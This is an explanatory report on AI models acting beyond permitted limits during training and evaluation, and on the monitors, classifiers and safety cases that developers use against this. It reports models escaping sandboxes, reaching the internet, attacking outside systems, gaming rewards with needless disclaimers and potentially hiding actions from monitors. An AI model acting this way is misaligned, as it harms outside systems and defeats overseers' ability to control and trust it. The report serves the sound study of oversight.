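Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and operate other software. The model acts through tool calls, which a program carries out. Training usually takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but if the sandbox has a gap, the model can affect real systems while it explores.

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model then queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi. This was a mild act, but it went beyond the limits OpenAI had set for the model.

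OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models around 20 September. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

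*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run in February in which a model called Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards. For example, it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The case shows unwanted exploration, but not an action outside the permitted scope. Anthropic restored a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. Restoring an earlier copy removes what the model has learned since, but it can't undo anything the model has done to an outside system.

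Several better-known cases from 2026 did not happen in training:

| Case | Setting | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview gamed its rewards | training | Anthropic discarded three days of training |
| OpenAI research model queried a chatbot | research | OpenAI paused training for 11 days |
| OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | evaluation | OpenAI hardened its research systems and paused some training for two weeks |
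| Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents | evaluation | Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations |
| A long-running OpenAI model took unwanted actions | internal use | OpenAI paused access and added monitoring |

In an evaluation, the model's weights don't change, so it isn't exploring in order to learn. Anthropic had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. The rate of misbehavior under those conditions is a poor guide to the rate in training.

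### What the companies require before training continues

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Like a shield, it checks proposed actions, but it comes without a proof of safety. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a similar classifier for them. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others an updated classifier.

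Anthropic modified the training version of the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. This conflicts with the advice from the quadrotor experiments, where penalizing each correction usually reduced unsafe proposals. A language model might respond to such a penalty by hiding its unsafe actions better. Leaving the classifier's output out of the reward would avoid this, but the model might then keep proposing unsafe actions, as an unpenalized agent in the lava grid may do.

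*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a slower system. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in that hour. The system can limit the damage from an unsafe action, but usually only after the model has carried it out.

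In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI called for faster intervention and said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim and acknowledges that an equally rigorous case for an AI model would be hard to make.

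The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, summarised the guidelines. They ask developers to:

- avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and penalize attempts to do so
- strengthen sandboxes and have models test them for gaps
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- monitor training live, with a system that can pause a run automatically before it leads to harm

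The monitoring should have high recall, meaning that it misses few unsafe actions, though this usually brings more false alarms. Suppose a monitor judges a million actions, 10 of which are unsafe. If it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, reviewers receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the 10 correct warnings. They may then start to dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments and left those environments in use.

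By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also described a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage of development. Cutting the connection works like masking because it removes the model's option of reaching the internet. But the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's own tests showed that models can find gaps in a sandbox, so the company also relies on monitoring.

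### Whether these checks have measured effects

In the main text of its August post, Anthropic does not say how many unsafe actions its classifier blocked or missed. OpenAI's guidelines recommend practices but do not measure what those practices prevent. In its own August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models, but it did not estimate how many unsafe actions monitoring stopped.

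*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the closest result, which comes from OpenAI's internal use of a model for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, OpenAI caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about how often misaligned actions are missed, although the engineers already knew these situations when they built the monitor. Replaying known failures also can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work, or how it would affect a model that is still learning.

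Anthropic ran a comparison, but it tested the effect of training environments, not of a check. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. They then put it in simulated cyber incidents where another language model produced the results of every tool call, so its actions could not affect a real system. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that rewarding cheating can make a model propose more dangerous actions, so any check would have more of them to catch.

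### What incident reports can and cannot measure

One confirmed incident during training proves that unsafe exploration happens in real training runs, and a detailed account can show what it looks like and which safeguard failed. Estimating how often it happens requires both the number of incidents and the number of runs or actions. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure doesn't include the number of runs or actions, and it isn't a count of incidents, because one incident can affect several organisations and one organisation can be affected several times.

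Better monitoring can also make safer training look more dangerous. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in a year and detects a quarter of them, so it reports 5. The next year, a new check cuts incidents to 10, but better monitoring detects 80 per cent of them, so the company reports 8.

Some incidents may leave no trace. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

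During its 11-day pause, OpenAI blocked internet access, repaired software and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. If its agents now cause fewer incidents, any of these changes could be the reason, as could a change in the models or their tasks.

To isolate the effect of a check, a company could train copies of one model on the same tasks with and without the check, using several random seeds. Training with real tools would expose outside systems to the unchecked copies. Simulated tool calls, like those in Anthropic's experiment, would avoid this, but a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which would help researchers judge how far results from simulated tools apply to real training.
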